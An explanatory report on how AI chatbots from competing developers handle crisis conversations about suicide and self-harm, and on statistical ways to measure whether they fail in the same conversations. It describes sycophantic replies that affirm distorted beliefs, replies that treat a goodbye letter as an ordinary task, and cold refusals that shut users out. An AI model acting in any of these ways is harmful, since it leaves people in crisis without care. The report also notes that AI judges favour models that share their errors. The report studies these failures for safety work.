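# Correlated failures in crisis conversations across different developers' AI models

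## How chatbots handle crisis conversations and what counts as a failure

People use general-purpose chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Meta AI for homework, code and recipes. Some people also tell them about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or another acute danger. A crisis conversation is one in which a user discloses or hints at such a danger. Each chatbot runs on a language model, a program that writes replies after training on very large amounts of text.

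Developers compete and do much of their safety work separately, but they face some of the same difficulties. *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today*, from Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose partners include AI companies and civil society groups, lists several, such as detecting risk and comforting a user without simply agreeing with them. If the models also fail in the same conversations, one company's model is a poor safeguard for another's, and a developer that finds a failure in its own product has a reason to warn its competitors.

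### How many people use chatbots this way

The closest thing to a count of crisis conversations comes from OpenAI's own traffic. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, and the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* calculated that these percentages come to roughly 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week. OpenAI warned that because these conversations are so rare, a small change in how it measures them can change the totals a lot, and that a detector sensitive enough to be useful will also flag some conversations wrongly.

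Surveys cover the broader use of AI for mental health support or advice, most of which presumably does not involve a crisis. In a poll by the health research organisation KFF (2026), 16% of US adults had used AI for mental health information in the past year. Among Americans aged 12 to 21, the share was 19.2%, or about 8.2 million people, in a *JAMA Pediatrics* study reported in KPRC Click2Houston's *Nearly 1 in 5 US teens and young adults* (2026). Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, described a study in which nearly a third of adults who use generative AI used it for this purpose, as did almost half of those users who were in severe psychological distress. But Dolan (2026), in *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support*, reported that only 2.7% of more than 24,000 students in England used chatbots for such support.

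Some of that spread comes from the questions. The study that Gawel described counts only people who already use AI, and "information" is a looser word than "support". But wording probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 2.7% and 19.2%. The surveys also differ on how alone these users are. Nearly all of the English students who turned to a chatbot were also getting help elsewhere, as Dolan noted, while nearly two-thirds of the young Americans had told nobody that they were using one, according to KPRC Click2Houston. Users who tell nobody may have no one else to notice a bad reply.

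### From the message to human help

Suppose a user who has spent an hour working on a job application with a chatbot writes that they have been thinking about ending their life. The model receives this message along with the earlier conversation and a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the developer. Anthropic includes guidance on sensitive conversations in Claude's system prompt.

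A detector may also check the message. This is usually a classifier, a smaller model that only sorts text into categories, here "possible crisis" or not. The result can change which model answers. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, OpenAI announced that it would send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before replying. In the company's tests, reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently.

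After the model writes its reply, another check may follow. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), classifiers automatically block replies that go against the model's safety training. OpenAI acknowledged in the same post that the classifiers had failed to block some content, usually because they rated it as less serious than it was.

Next to the reply, the user may see a crisis banner with helplines. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* explains that this banner comes from a detection system separate from Claude. The reply and the banner can therefore fail separately, so a user may get a clumsy reply with a correct banner or a good reply with no banner. After a Claude user sees the banner, it does not reappear for about two hours. Bell and Richardson (2026), in *An update on our mental health work*, describe how Gemini instead keeps the option to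 contact a hotline visible for the rest of the conversation.

In most cases the chatbot does nothing further, and the user has to call the helpline. Anthropic does not share any of the conversation with the helpline. Clinicians distinguish this kind of referral from a "warm handoff", in which a provider connects the person directly to the next source of care. In *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for a Partnership on AI workshop, Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) knew of no company that escalated self-harm cases to the police or to direct human support as of early 2026.

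Two developers have since added a human step. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets an adult name a friend or relative in advance. If automated monitoring flags a serious concern about self-harm, the app warns the user that it may notify this contact, and a small team of trained people reviews the case. If the reviewers agree that the concern is serious, the contact gets a short notice that includes none of the chat. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) describes a similar process for teenagers whose parents use its supervision tools. A dedicated AI system flags worrying chats, and people check each one before the parent gets an alert. Meta is also building a way to contact emergency services when someone seems to be at imminent risk.

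Detectors, banners, system prompts and alerts make up the product layer, which is everything a chatbot app adds around the model. This layer matters when interpreting test results because researchers often access a model through an API (the connection developers offer to programmers), which lacks much of the product layer.

### What shapes the reply, and what developers may have in common

The model's own behaviour comes from training. In the first stage, pretraining, it learns to predict very large amounts of text, much of it from the public web. What people have written there about despair and how to answer it influences the model's responses. Developers use overlapping sources, so pretraining is one stage where a shared weakness could begin.

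In preference tuning, a later stage of training, the model produces replies, human raters or another model judge which ones are better, and training rewards the preferred kind. Anthropic combines human feedback with data it generates from its own ideas about Claude's character. Competitors could end up with similar models without sharing any of this data if their raters like similar things. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that training on human feedback favours agreeable replies, which are a poor fit for a user whose beliefs are part of the danger.

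Raters usually follow written instructions, called rater guidelines, about which replies to prefer. OpenAI calls its guides "taxonomies". They describe ideal and undesired behaviour in sensitive conversations, and clinicians help by writing ideal answers and rating replies. Different companies' guidelines may be similar because they draw on the same clinical advice and must comply with the same laws. OpenAI uses its taxonomies both to teach the model and to track its performance, so the company's own scores might not reveal something a taxonomy left out.

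In the product layer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all hired the same contractor, ThroughLine, a New Zealand startup that maintains a checked network of 1,600 helplines in 180 countries, according to Reuters' *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* (2026). An outdated entry in that directory could reach users of competing chatbots on the same day. But ThroughLine becomes involved only after a company's own system has flagged the user, so sharing it could not cause several models to miss the same hint.

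Different developers' models may also fail in the same conversations simply because those conversations are hard. Partnership on AI's *When A Chatbot Becomes Your Therapist* observes that the leading companies still mostly solve similar problems separately. Models from two teams that have never exchanged any text could still mishandle the same ambiguous message, just as two tired counsellors could.

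### The main kinds of failure

The examples below are invented.

A chatbot can fail by missing an indirect signal of crisis. For example, a user says that their family would have less to worry about without them, then asks for help with a household budget, and the model provides a good budget but doesn't address the first remark. Saltz and Leibowicz explain that feeling like a burden to others is a recognised warning sign, even when nobody has used the word "suicide". Such signals may also be many messages apart or in different chats. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes one remedy, short "safety summaries" that carry earlier warning signs into later conversations.

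In other cases the model recognizes the danger but gives the person little they can use. Someone in Dublin writes that they do not feel safe tonight, and the reply is warm, takes the statement seriously, and recommends an American phone number. Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) call this the recognition-action gap in *DistressBench*, a test built from conversations written by clinicians. By their standard, a reply that offers some route to human help can still fall into the gap if it leaves out the particular service or safety step the clinician asked for.

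Agreement can also do harm. A user says their friends only pretend to like them, and the model replies that the user is right to trust their instincts about people. Or a user believes a neighbour's porch light is flashing messages at them, and the model helps work out the code. This is called sycophancy, which Anthropic defines as telling people what they want to hear rather than what is true or would help them. It can be hard to distinguish from good care at first, because a good clinician also begins by taking the pain seriously. According to Saltz and Leibowicz, the difference is that the clinician then gently questions the distorted thought.

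A model may also treat a crisis as a practical task. For example, a user who said earlier in the chat that they want to die asks for help wording a goodbye letter to their sister, and the model improves the letter. Transluce, a research organisation, tested 77 model variants with simulated users in August 2026 and found that many of the remaining problems in recent models take this form.

The opposite error is a cold refusal, in which the user discloses something painful and the chatbot replies with a link and one sentence saying it cannot discuss the topic. The reply contains nothing dangerous and would pass a test that only checks whether the model refused, but the user may feel shut out. ThroughLine's founder, Elliot Taylor, told Reuters that when a chatbot shuts down such a conversation, "no one knows that happened", and the person may still have no support. Meta says it is using clinicians'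 feedback to keep Meta AI from ending these exchanges too abruptly.

Finally, a model can start well and get worse. It might respond to a disclosure with care and a helpline on the first evening, then two hundred messages later go along with a plan it would have questioned at the start. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages with a clear risk and in 86% of longer scenarios. The longer scenarios also checked for different and subtler things, so length alone may not account for the drop.

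### Failure by whose standard?

Clinicians do not always agree on what counts as a failure. Those who rated replies for OpenAI reached the same verdict only 71–77% of the time. The clinicians who worked with Rein and colleagues disagreed over whether a good reply must name the user's distress outright or can acknowledge it implicitly. Saltz and Leibowicz report a more basic debate within the mental health field over how far people should be sorted by level of risk, if at all. They also note that emergency intervention can endanger people from groups that face more police violence. Transluce built this uncertainty into its test. Of the 14 behaviours it measures, seven have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, and seven, including creative writing about suicide, are grey areas.

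For this reason, this report counts a reply as a failure only when it misses a stated criterion of a test, either by doing something harmful or by leaving out something needed. The failure rate can depend heavily on which criteria are counted. Rein and colleagues gave each conversation its own list of 6 to 20 criteria and tested 25 models on all the conversations. The median pass rate was 94.5% on the criteria about avoiding harmful content, but the median model met every criterion in just 2.3% of conversations. If any missed criterion counts as a failure, nearly all models fail in nearly all conversations, and their failures overlap simply because failure is so common.

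Even with the criterion fixed, models can fail in the same way in two senses. Developers have a shared failure mode when several developers' models show a type of failure at similar rates. Co-failure occurs when two or more models fail in the same conversation. Suppose that two companies' models are tested on the same 100 conversations and each misses an indirect signal in 20 of them. The models share a failure mode whether or not they miss the same 20. If they do miss the same 20, a user who turned to the second chatbot after the first missed the signal would gain nothing. If the two sets do not overlap, the second chatbot would have caught every signal that the first one missed. The failure rates are identical in both cases, so average scores cannot be used to distinguish them.

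## How to measure whether models fail together

To find out whether two models fail in the same conversations, researchers need each model's result for every conversation, not just its average. They can record these results in a table with a row for each conversation and a column for each model, marking failures 1 and passes 0. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) call this table the failure matrix in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*. By "ecosystem-level" they mean considering all the products one person could turn to, rather than each product separately.

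The average of a column is one model's failure rate. A row shows how one user would have fared with each model. If a row contains only 1s, switching to another chatbot would not have helped that user. The share of such rows is the all-fail rate.

### Two models

Suppose that models A and B face the same 1,000 crisis conversations. Each fails in 200 of them, and in 100 conversations both fail.

| | B fails | B passes | Total |
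|---|---|---|---|
| A fails | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| A passes | 100 | 700 | 800 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Both models fail in 100 of the 1,000 conversations, a joint failure rate of 10%. Whether that is high depends on how often two models with nothing in common would be expected to fail together. An assumption about that rate is called a null model. The simplest is independence, which means that knowing A's result in a conversation doesn't help predict B's. Under independence, both models would fail in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of conversations, or 40. The other 60 joint failures are excess co-failure, the overlap that the null model does not predict.

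There are other ways to express the same overlap. When A fails, the probability that B also fails is 100/200 = 50%, compared with B's overall rate of 20%. The phi coefficient puts the excess on the scale of a correlation, where 0 means independence and 1 means that the models fail in exactly the same conversations. If p(A) and p(B) are the two failure rates, then:

φ = (joint failure rate − p(A) × p(B)) / √(p(A) × (1 − p(A)) × p(B) × (1 − p(B)))

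In the example, this is (0.10 − 0.04) / 0.16 = 0.375.

Phi is useful for comparing many pairs, but it can mislead when one model is much better than the other. Suppose B failed in only 50 conversations, all of them among A's 200. Phi would be about 0.46, which looks moderate. But A would be useless as a backup for B, because it fails every time B does, while B would succeed in three in four of the conversations where A fails. Phi cannot show this difference because it is the same in both directions. *RouteAudit* (2026), a paper that compares programs for checking answers to maths problems, lists each pair's failure rates, joint failure rate, conditional probabilities and phi side by side. Reports on crisis tests could do the same without any extra testing.

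All of these numbers are hard to interpret when failure rates are very high or very low. If missing any criterion counts as a failure, two independent models as good as the median one in Rein and colleagues' test would both fail in about 95% of conversations. If two models each fail in 1% of conversations, independence predicts one shared failure in 10,000. In a test with 1,000 conversations, a single shared failure would look like ten times the expected rate.

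Researchers who compare language models often use a relative of phi called error consistency. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, explain why it needs a correction for accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. For two models that are right half of the time, this figure is 50%. Error consistency therefore subtracts the agreement expected by chance and divides by the most that could remain:

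k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

In the example, A and B agree in 80% of conversations (100 shared failures and 700 shared passes). They would agree in 68% by chance, so k = (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.375. This equals phi because the two models have the same failure rate.

None of these numbers depends on how the models failed. In the same conversation, A might ignore a remark about being a burden while B notices it and recommends a helpline in the wrong country. On multiple-choice tests, researchers can count how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The closest equivalent for crisis conversations would be how often both models miss the same criterion when both fail. If they miss the same one in 60 of the 100 shared failures, the agreement is 60%. But if nearly all failures are missed indirect signals, agreement would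 be high even between unrelated models.

### Some conversations are harder than others

Some conversations are harder than others, which the simple independence calculation ignores. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 conversations are hard and each model has a 60% chance of failing in each of them, while the other 800 are easy and the chance is 10%. Each model still fails in 200 conversations on average, 120 hard and 80 easy. If the models fail independently within each group, they will share about 200 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 72 failures in the hard conversations and 800 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 8 in the easy ones. Accounting for difficulty therefore raises the expected number of shared failures from 40 to 80, which leaves only 20 of the observed 100 unexplained.

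In general, when both models have the same chance of failing in any given conversation, the expected joint failure rate is the square of the average failure rate plus the variance of that chance across conversations. Here the square and the variance are both 0.04. The more the conversations differ in difficulty, the more failures any two models will share. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses the same relationship to calculate how much a majority vote can gain when the answers are correlated.

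The remaining 20 are probably not due to chance, because the number of shared failures would typically vary by about 7 from one test to another. With only 100 conversations, the same pattern would be 10 shared failures where difficulty predicts 8, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

The two chatbots write their replies separately, so the explanation for the 20 must be some feature of the conversations that raises both models' chance of failing and that the split into hard and easy did not capture. Some of the hard conversations may be so ambiguous that many counsellors would also misread them, or they may contain a kind of remark that both developers' rater guidelines overlook. We can't tell which from the failure matrix, because it would look the same in both cases.

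### Three or more models

With a third model, the pairwise numbers no longer determine the all-fail rate. Suppose A, B and C each fail in 20% of conversations and each pair fails together in 8%. Phi is then 0.25 for every pair, but the all-fail rate can be anywhere from 0 to 8%.

| Conversations out of 1,000 | No failure shared by all three | Only difficulty matters (200 hard, 800 easy) | Every shared failure involves all three |
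|---|---|---|---|
| No model fails | 640 | 596 | 560 |
| Exactly one fails | 120 | 252 | 360 |
| Exactly two fail | 240 | 108 | 0 |
| All three fail | 0 | 44 | 80 |

If the three chatbots never all failed together, a user who tried every one would always get at least one good reply. If their failures overlapped completely, 80 users in 1,000 would get no good reply, compared with 8 if the chatbots failed independently.

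*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) shows that, in general, the failure rates and pairwise correlations of three or more models are not enough to determine their all-fail rate. It also describes a "common shock" model, in which a few queries make every model fail and the models otherwise fail independently. Suppose all the models fail together in about 5.9% of crisis conversations, and each fails independently in 15% of the rest. Each model's failure rate is again 20%, and each pair's joint failure rate is again 8%.

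The difference grows with more models. With ten models, the common shock would still leave 59 users in 1,000 without a good reply, compared with about one in 1,000 if only the split into hard and easy conversations mattered, even though the pairwise correlations are identical in both cases.

### How often do models make the same mistakes?

The large studies of correlated errors mostly use exam-style questions with one right answer, which are easy to grade. These studies are the best evidence on how similar competing models are in general, but they do not measure how often chatbots fail a suicidal user.

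Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models using two public leaderboards and a task in which models rated CVs. For each pair of models on the leaderboards, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the average was 60%. Each question had three wrong options, so random picks among them would match 33% of the time. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and 12,032 questions, most of which had ten options, the average was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random picks.

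Part of this agreement comes from shared ownership. In a regression that adjusted for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed more often than other pairs, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm. These differences are small compared with the overall agreement, so using models from different developers reduces it only a little. Accurate models also agreed more with each other, even when they came from different companies. In one case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer more than 99.8% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

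However, random picking is a weak baseline, because exam writers choose wrong options that look plausible, and two students who have never met will often pick the same one. The measure also covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it does not show how often that happens. Two models that rarely get the same question wrong could be excellent backups for each other, even if they pick the same wrong answer whenever both fail.

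Goel and colleagues partly addressed this by adjusting for each model's accuracy. Their measure, CAPA, extends error consistency so that two different wrong answers count as disagreement, and uses the probability each model gives to every option. A score of 0 means two models agree as often as unrelated models with the same accuracy would. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each only with models from other developers in the same band. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors overlapped beyond chance. Goel and colleagues concluded that question difficulty explained little of this trend, because errors were only slightly more alike on harder questions.

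The way researchers define an error can also create a correlation. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Their errors correlated at 0.77 on average, and Spiro concluded that the three models work like a single oracle with some noise. But each error is the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Because the outcome is the same for every model, subtracting it can make the errors correlate even when the forecasts don't.

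Suppose half of the questions resolve as yes and two forecasters give random forecasts around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Their errors would correlate at about 0.86 even though their forecasts are unrelated. The 0.77 correlation is therefore weak evidence that the models produce their forecasts in similar ways. More convincing evidence of a shared failure mode is that all three models overestimated the chance of yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

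### Is it only difficulty?

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the same two leaderboards with a null model that allows some items to be harder than others. They borrowed it from item response theory, which psychologists use to design and score exams. The probability that a model gets an item right is:

P(right) = Φ(a × θ + d)

Here θ is the model's ability, d is higher for easier items, and a measures how well the item separates strong models from weak ones. Φ converts the result into a probability. Jo and colleagues estimated these values from the data, subtracted the predicted results from the actual ones and checked whether the differences still correlated. The correlations were much smaller than under the null models of Kim and Goel, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

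This seems to contradict Goel and colleagues, but the two teams adjusted for different things. Goel and colleagues checked whether errors were more alike on harder questions than on easier ones. Jo and colleagues gave every answer option its own difficulty, so a wrong option that all the models tend to choose counts as a hard item. That null model is generous, because if all the developers had trained on the same web page with the same mistake, their models would choose the same wrong option and the analysis would attribute the agreement to difficulty.

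Jo and colleagues demonstrated a version of this problem themselves. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlation between them seemed to vanish, although these models probably have a lot in common. It reappeared as they added other companies' models. They found the same pattern in 57 small models that they trained to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The 40 random forests in this group, which combine many decision trees, looked unrelated until the comparison included other types of model. If every model in a group fails on the same items, the results contain no evidence that those items could be easy for any model.

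Jo and colleagues also proved that a null model with enough hidden features can make any pattern of results look independent. For HELM, they could not tell whether the models were independent or so similar that the method could not detect the similarity. On Hugging Face, which has a wider range of contributors, the models formed two clusters. The clusters seemed to match who had made the models and how, and did not reflect which subjects the models were good at. They concluded that at least some of the similarity on Hugging Face was real.

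Another approach is to examine which pairs of models share errors. A question that is hard for every model should raise the overlap for every pair, so it would not explain why some pairs share more errors than others with similar accuracy. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict these differences from unrelated text. They collected replies from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. For each of the 703 possible pairs, they measured how much smaller the two models' replies became when compressed together rather than separately. The reduction is greatest when the replies have a similar structure. To exclude the effects of length and character frequencies, they also compressed scrambled copies of the replies and removed whatever these could explain.

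Pairs whose replies differed more by this measure shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, after adjusting for accuracy and for how similar the replies were in meaning. The average partial correlation was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122). The effect was modest, and it weakened to −0.128 and −0.106 with two stronger measures of meaning. Still, it suggests that models carry habits from one task to another and that these habits affect which errors they share. Training, instructions and sampling settings could all contribute to these habits, and the result does not show which of them do.

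Groups of five models that Tieman and Markou selected for diversity also did slightly better in a majority vote. These groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for groups of similar accuracy.

Two details of Tieman and Markou's method would be useful in crisis tests. First, they split the overlap into the chance that both models are wrong when at least one is, and the chance that they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. In the worked example, at least one model fails in 300 conversations and both fail in 100, so the first number is 33%. If both models miss the same criterion in 60 of those 100, the second is 60%. Multiplying the two gives 20%, so both models fail in the same way in 20% of the conversations where at least one fails. Second, they accounted for each model appearing in 37 of the 703 pairs. One unusual model can affect all 37 results, so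 a study that treats the pairs as independent observations will look more certain than it should.

### How often do all the models fail?

Pairwise studies cannot show how often all the models fail on the same input, and fewer researchers have measured this all-fail rate directly. Toups and colleagues did so for commercial programs that recognised spoken commands, facial emotions or the sentiment of a text between 2020 and 2022. They used 11 datasets, each with results for three competing programs from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. In every dataset, the all-fail rate was higher than it would have been if the programs had failed independently. In a speech dataset called DIGIT, the three programs failed on 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2% of recordings. With independent failures, all three would have failed on about 2.7% of the recordings, but the actual all-fail rate was 12.9%.

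Updates to the programs did little to reduce these shared failures. On average, only 10% of a program's improvements were in cases that both competitors got wrong, although these made up 27% of the cases it could have improved on. When Amazon's sentiment program got better on one dataset, it fixed 78 cases that all three programs had got wrong but made 78 new mistakes in cases that the other two already got wrong. A developer can therefore lower its program's failure rate without helping the people whom every program fails.

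Studies of language models have found that every model rejects the same person less often than the pairwise correlations might suggest. Gorecki and Hardt (2025), in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, tested 50 models on six prediction tasks with four versions of the prompt. The models were similar, but they rarely all rejected the same person. Kim and colleagues found more exclusion in a simulated job market, where 20 firms each picked a language model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with the close to zero that would be expected from random rankings. Some of those applicants may have been a poor fit for the job, so the 20% is not a failure rate.

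Evaluation errors can inflate an all-fail rate, as they did in Chen's results. In June 2026, Chen reported that 67 models from 21 providers had all failed on 17 of 330 competition maths problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model based on the models' pairwise correlations predicted only about 2%, so the higher rate seemed to be evidence of a common shock. In September, the project's web page, *When Every Model Is Wrong at Once, No Ensemble Can Win* (2026), published a correction after an audit found that all 17 cases were evaluation errors. Sixteen involved faulty grading, such as an answer key in a form that no reply could match, and in the other the answer had been cut off.

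The corrected count was 0 out of 330. Similar results on programming and science questions also disappeared, and the only question that every model still failed was one that human or machine raters could reasonably call ambiguous. Chen's mathematical argument does not depend on these numbers, and a count of 0 in 330 is still compatible with a true all-fail rate of up to about 1%. But the episode shows that a broken criterion produces the same row of 1s as a real blind spot, so someone has to read the conversations to tell which it is.

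This is a bigger risk in crisis tests, which have no answer key. All the models might fail a disputed criterion together even though some clinicians would have accepted their replies.

Using language models to judge other models' replies can cause the opposite error. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade free-text answers from 39 models without showing the judges the correct answers. All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjusting for the graded models' accuracy. A judge that misses the same indirect signals as the chatbots would pass the replies in which they all failed.

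### Which number answers which question

Raw co-failure is the measure that matters for practical safety. In the worked example, a user whom A has failed has a 50% chance of getting a better reply from B, whether the shared failures come from difficult conversations, overlapping training text or something else. Chen notes that a system that picks one of several models' answers to pass on cannot be right more often than 1 minus the all-fail rate. A system that combines replies might beat this limit, for instance by adding the correct helpline from one reply to the more thoughtful response in another.

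To study why models fail together, researchers need to measure excess co-failure. A researcher who suspects that similar preference tuning is a cause first has to subtract the overlap that would exist without it, most obviously the overlap due to difficulty. But this correction can remove too much. If every developer's rater guidelines overlooked remarks about being a burden, conversations with such remarks would be hard for all the models. A null model that estimates difficulty from the models' own results would then remove the effect the researcher is looking for.

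Toups and colleagues kept independence as their null model because what is hard for one group of models or people may be easy for another. Crisis researchers could instead ask clinicians to rate how difficult each conversation is before testing any models on it. If several models fail together in conversations that clinicians rated easy, difficulty is a poor explanation for the shared failures.

Jo and colleagues recommend that researchers decide on theoretical grounds what the null model may account for, try several reasonable null models, and investigate any differences in the results. They admit that nobody yet knows what a suitable null model for free text would look like. Unlike raw co-failure, any figure for excess co-failure in crisis replies therefore depends on a debatable assumption.

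Running each conversation several times would help with both kinds of question. A model's replies vary, so A would not fail in exactly the same 200 conversations on a second run. If it failed again in 100 of those 200, switching to B would be no better than rerunning A. In Chen's June paper, errors correlated at 0.80 between repeated answers from a single model and at 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy, so a different model gave a better second opinion, at least on those questions.

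## What tests of short crisis exchanges show across developers

Several research teams have sent the same crisis messages to models from competing developers. Most of their tests use a single message or a few turns, usually through an API without much of the product layer. The results are largely consistent about which kinds of failure are common, but they provide much less evidence on whether the models fail in the same conversations.

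### How DistressBench works

DistressBench, which the data company Scale AI published in October 2026, is the most detailed of these tests. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 English conversations. Of these, 299 have one message, and nearly all the others have three. The conversations cover 23 types of situation, including suicide planning, psychosis, eating disorders and grief. In 165 of them, the user only hints at the distress.

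For each conversation, a clinician wrote notes, a Google model turned them into a draft list of criteria, and the clinician revised the list. Clinicians kept only 531 of the 4,613 drafted criteria word for word and added 1,731 new ones. The finished test has 6,901 criteria, each weighted from 1 to 20 by its importance in that conversation. A reply's score is the weight of the criteria it meets as a share of the conversation's total weight. If the total is 120 and the reply misses only one criterion, with a weight of 18, it scores 85%.

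Rein and colleagues ran 25 models from ten developers three times on every conversation, and a panel of three language models graded the replies. In conversations with several turns, the model wrote every reply but the panel graded only the last. The median score was 71.4%. The clinicians' sample replies scored 98.7%, so nearly all the criteria can be met, although the clinicians, unlike the models, could see the criteria while writing.

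| Developer | Models tested | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 4 | 41.2% | 88.4% |
| Thinking Machines | 1 | 78.5% | 78.5% |
| Alibaba | 2 | 72.9% | 77.6% |
| OpenAI | 4 | 63.7% | 76.4% |
| Moonshot | 2 | 73.4% | 75.2% |
| Anthropic | 4 | 68.0% | 71.6% |
| Zhipu | 1 | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 69.2% | 69.7% |
| Google | 3 | 66.9% | 68.9% |
| Mistral | 2 | 58.8% | 59.1% |

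Meta made both the highest-scoring model, Muse Spark 1.2, and the lowest-scoring, the older Llama 4 Maverick. Llama often missed that the user was in crisis, and met only 20.2% of the criteria on recognising distress. Length may explain part of the difference. Muse Spark 1.2 wrote a median of 747 words per reply and Llama wrote 111, and a longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion. When Rein and colleagues adjusted for length, Muse Spark 1.2 fell from first place to seventh. They think this adjustment probably overcorrects, because including a safety plan or a list of helplines makes a reply longer.

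### Harmless replies with too little help

Rein and colleagues group the criteria into seven dimensions. The models did very well at avoiding harm and much worse at actively helping.

| Dimension | Median pass rate | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids shaming or lecturing the user | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoids harmful suggestions | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Responds with compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognises the distress and its type | 82.5% | 93.3% |
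| Gives suitable crisis resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| Offers steps that reduce the distress (de-escalation) | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Explains that it is not a clinician (disclaimer) | 8.3% | 84.6% |

Several models met more than 85% of the criteria on compassion but less than half of those on de-escalation. Their replies were kind and harmless but did little to help the person through the next hour. The models also did hardly any better when the situation was more urgent, averaging 70.0% when the user was planning to harm themselves and 71.9% when they were already acting on it.

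Rein and colleagues measured the recognition-action gap by taking every conversation in which a model met all the criteria for recognising the crisis and checking whether it missed at least one required resource. Across models, this happened in 12,824 of 36,337 conversations, or 35.3%. The rate was 15.9% for the strongest model and 69.6% for the weakest, though the weakest recognised the crisis so rarely that its figure comes from only 322 conversations.

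The 35.3% gap does not mean that the models left a third of these users with nowhere to seek help. Rein and colleagues coded a random sample of 200 gap conversations. A language model did the initial coding, and an author checked 20 of the conversations.

| In the 200 gap conversations | Share |
|---|---|
| Some route to human help at any point | 94.5% |
| Some route to human help in the final reply | 82.0% |
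| A crisis line or emergency service at any point | 77.0% |
| A crisis line or emergency service in the final reply | 58.5% |
| No route that was adequate to the risk | 8.0% |
| No route at all | 5.5% |

Most of the gap therefore consists of generic or incomplete advice. If 5.5% of gap conversations offered no route to help, that is about 2% of all the conversations in which a model recognised the crisis. Some of the other failures result from grading only the last reply. In 25 of the 120 sampled multi-turn conversations, the model had offered a route to help earlier and did not repeat it. Whether that matters probably depends on the user. Someone who ignored a helpline number in the first reply may need to see it again in the third, but repeating it each time can feel dismissive.

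The gap doesn't seem to come from using language models as graders. Three clinicians independently graded replies from four models to 75 of the conversations. The gap was 38.0% by their majority verdicts and 38.6% by those of the panel of models. Any two clinicians agreed on 83.4% of criteria overall and on 89.5% of those about resources, where the grader mostly has to check whether a specific thing is there. They agreed least, at 75.1%, on whether a reply had recognised the distress, so the recognition part of the recognition-action gap is less certain than the action part.

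It is less clear that a higher score means better care. The clinicians also rated whether they would send each final reply to the user. Replies a clinician would send met 66.5% of the criteria by that clinician's count, compared with 58.2% for replies they would not send. This difference is fairly small, and it is weak evidence because the clinicians hardly agreed about which replies to send.

Other tests have found a similar imbalance. Rein and colleagues describe a 2026 Harvard Business School working paper in which Kate Bentley and colleagues tested ten general-purpose models with VERA-MH. One language model plays users designed by clinicians, and another grades the chatbot's replies. The models did best at detecting risk, and none scored above 30 out of 100 on guiding the user to human care. The order of the skills is the same as in DistressBench, but the weak scores are far lower than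 DistressBench's 70.3% median for resources. VERA-MH comes from Spring Health, a mental health company, and *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* lists Bentley, Belli and colleagues as affiliated with it. VERA-MH and DistressBench use different conversations, criteria and judges, which makes it less likely that the shared pattern comes from one test's design.

In *Evaluating the clinical safety of large language models*, Santos, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller comparison of older models from six developers. They collected 30 replies from each to one-message disclosures, including suicidal thoughts, domestic abuse and threats to other people. Mental health experts checked the replies for five behaviours: naming the risk, showing empathy, encouraging the user to seek help, giving a specific resource and inviting the user to keep talking.

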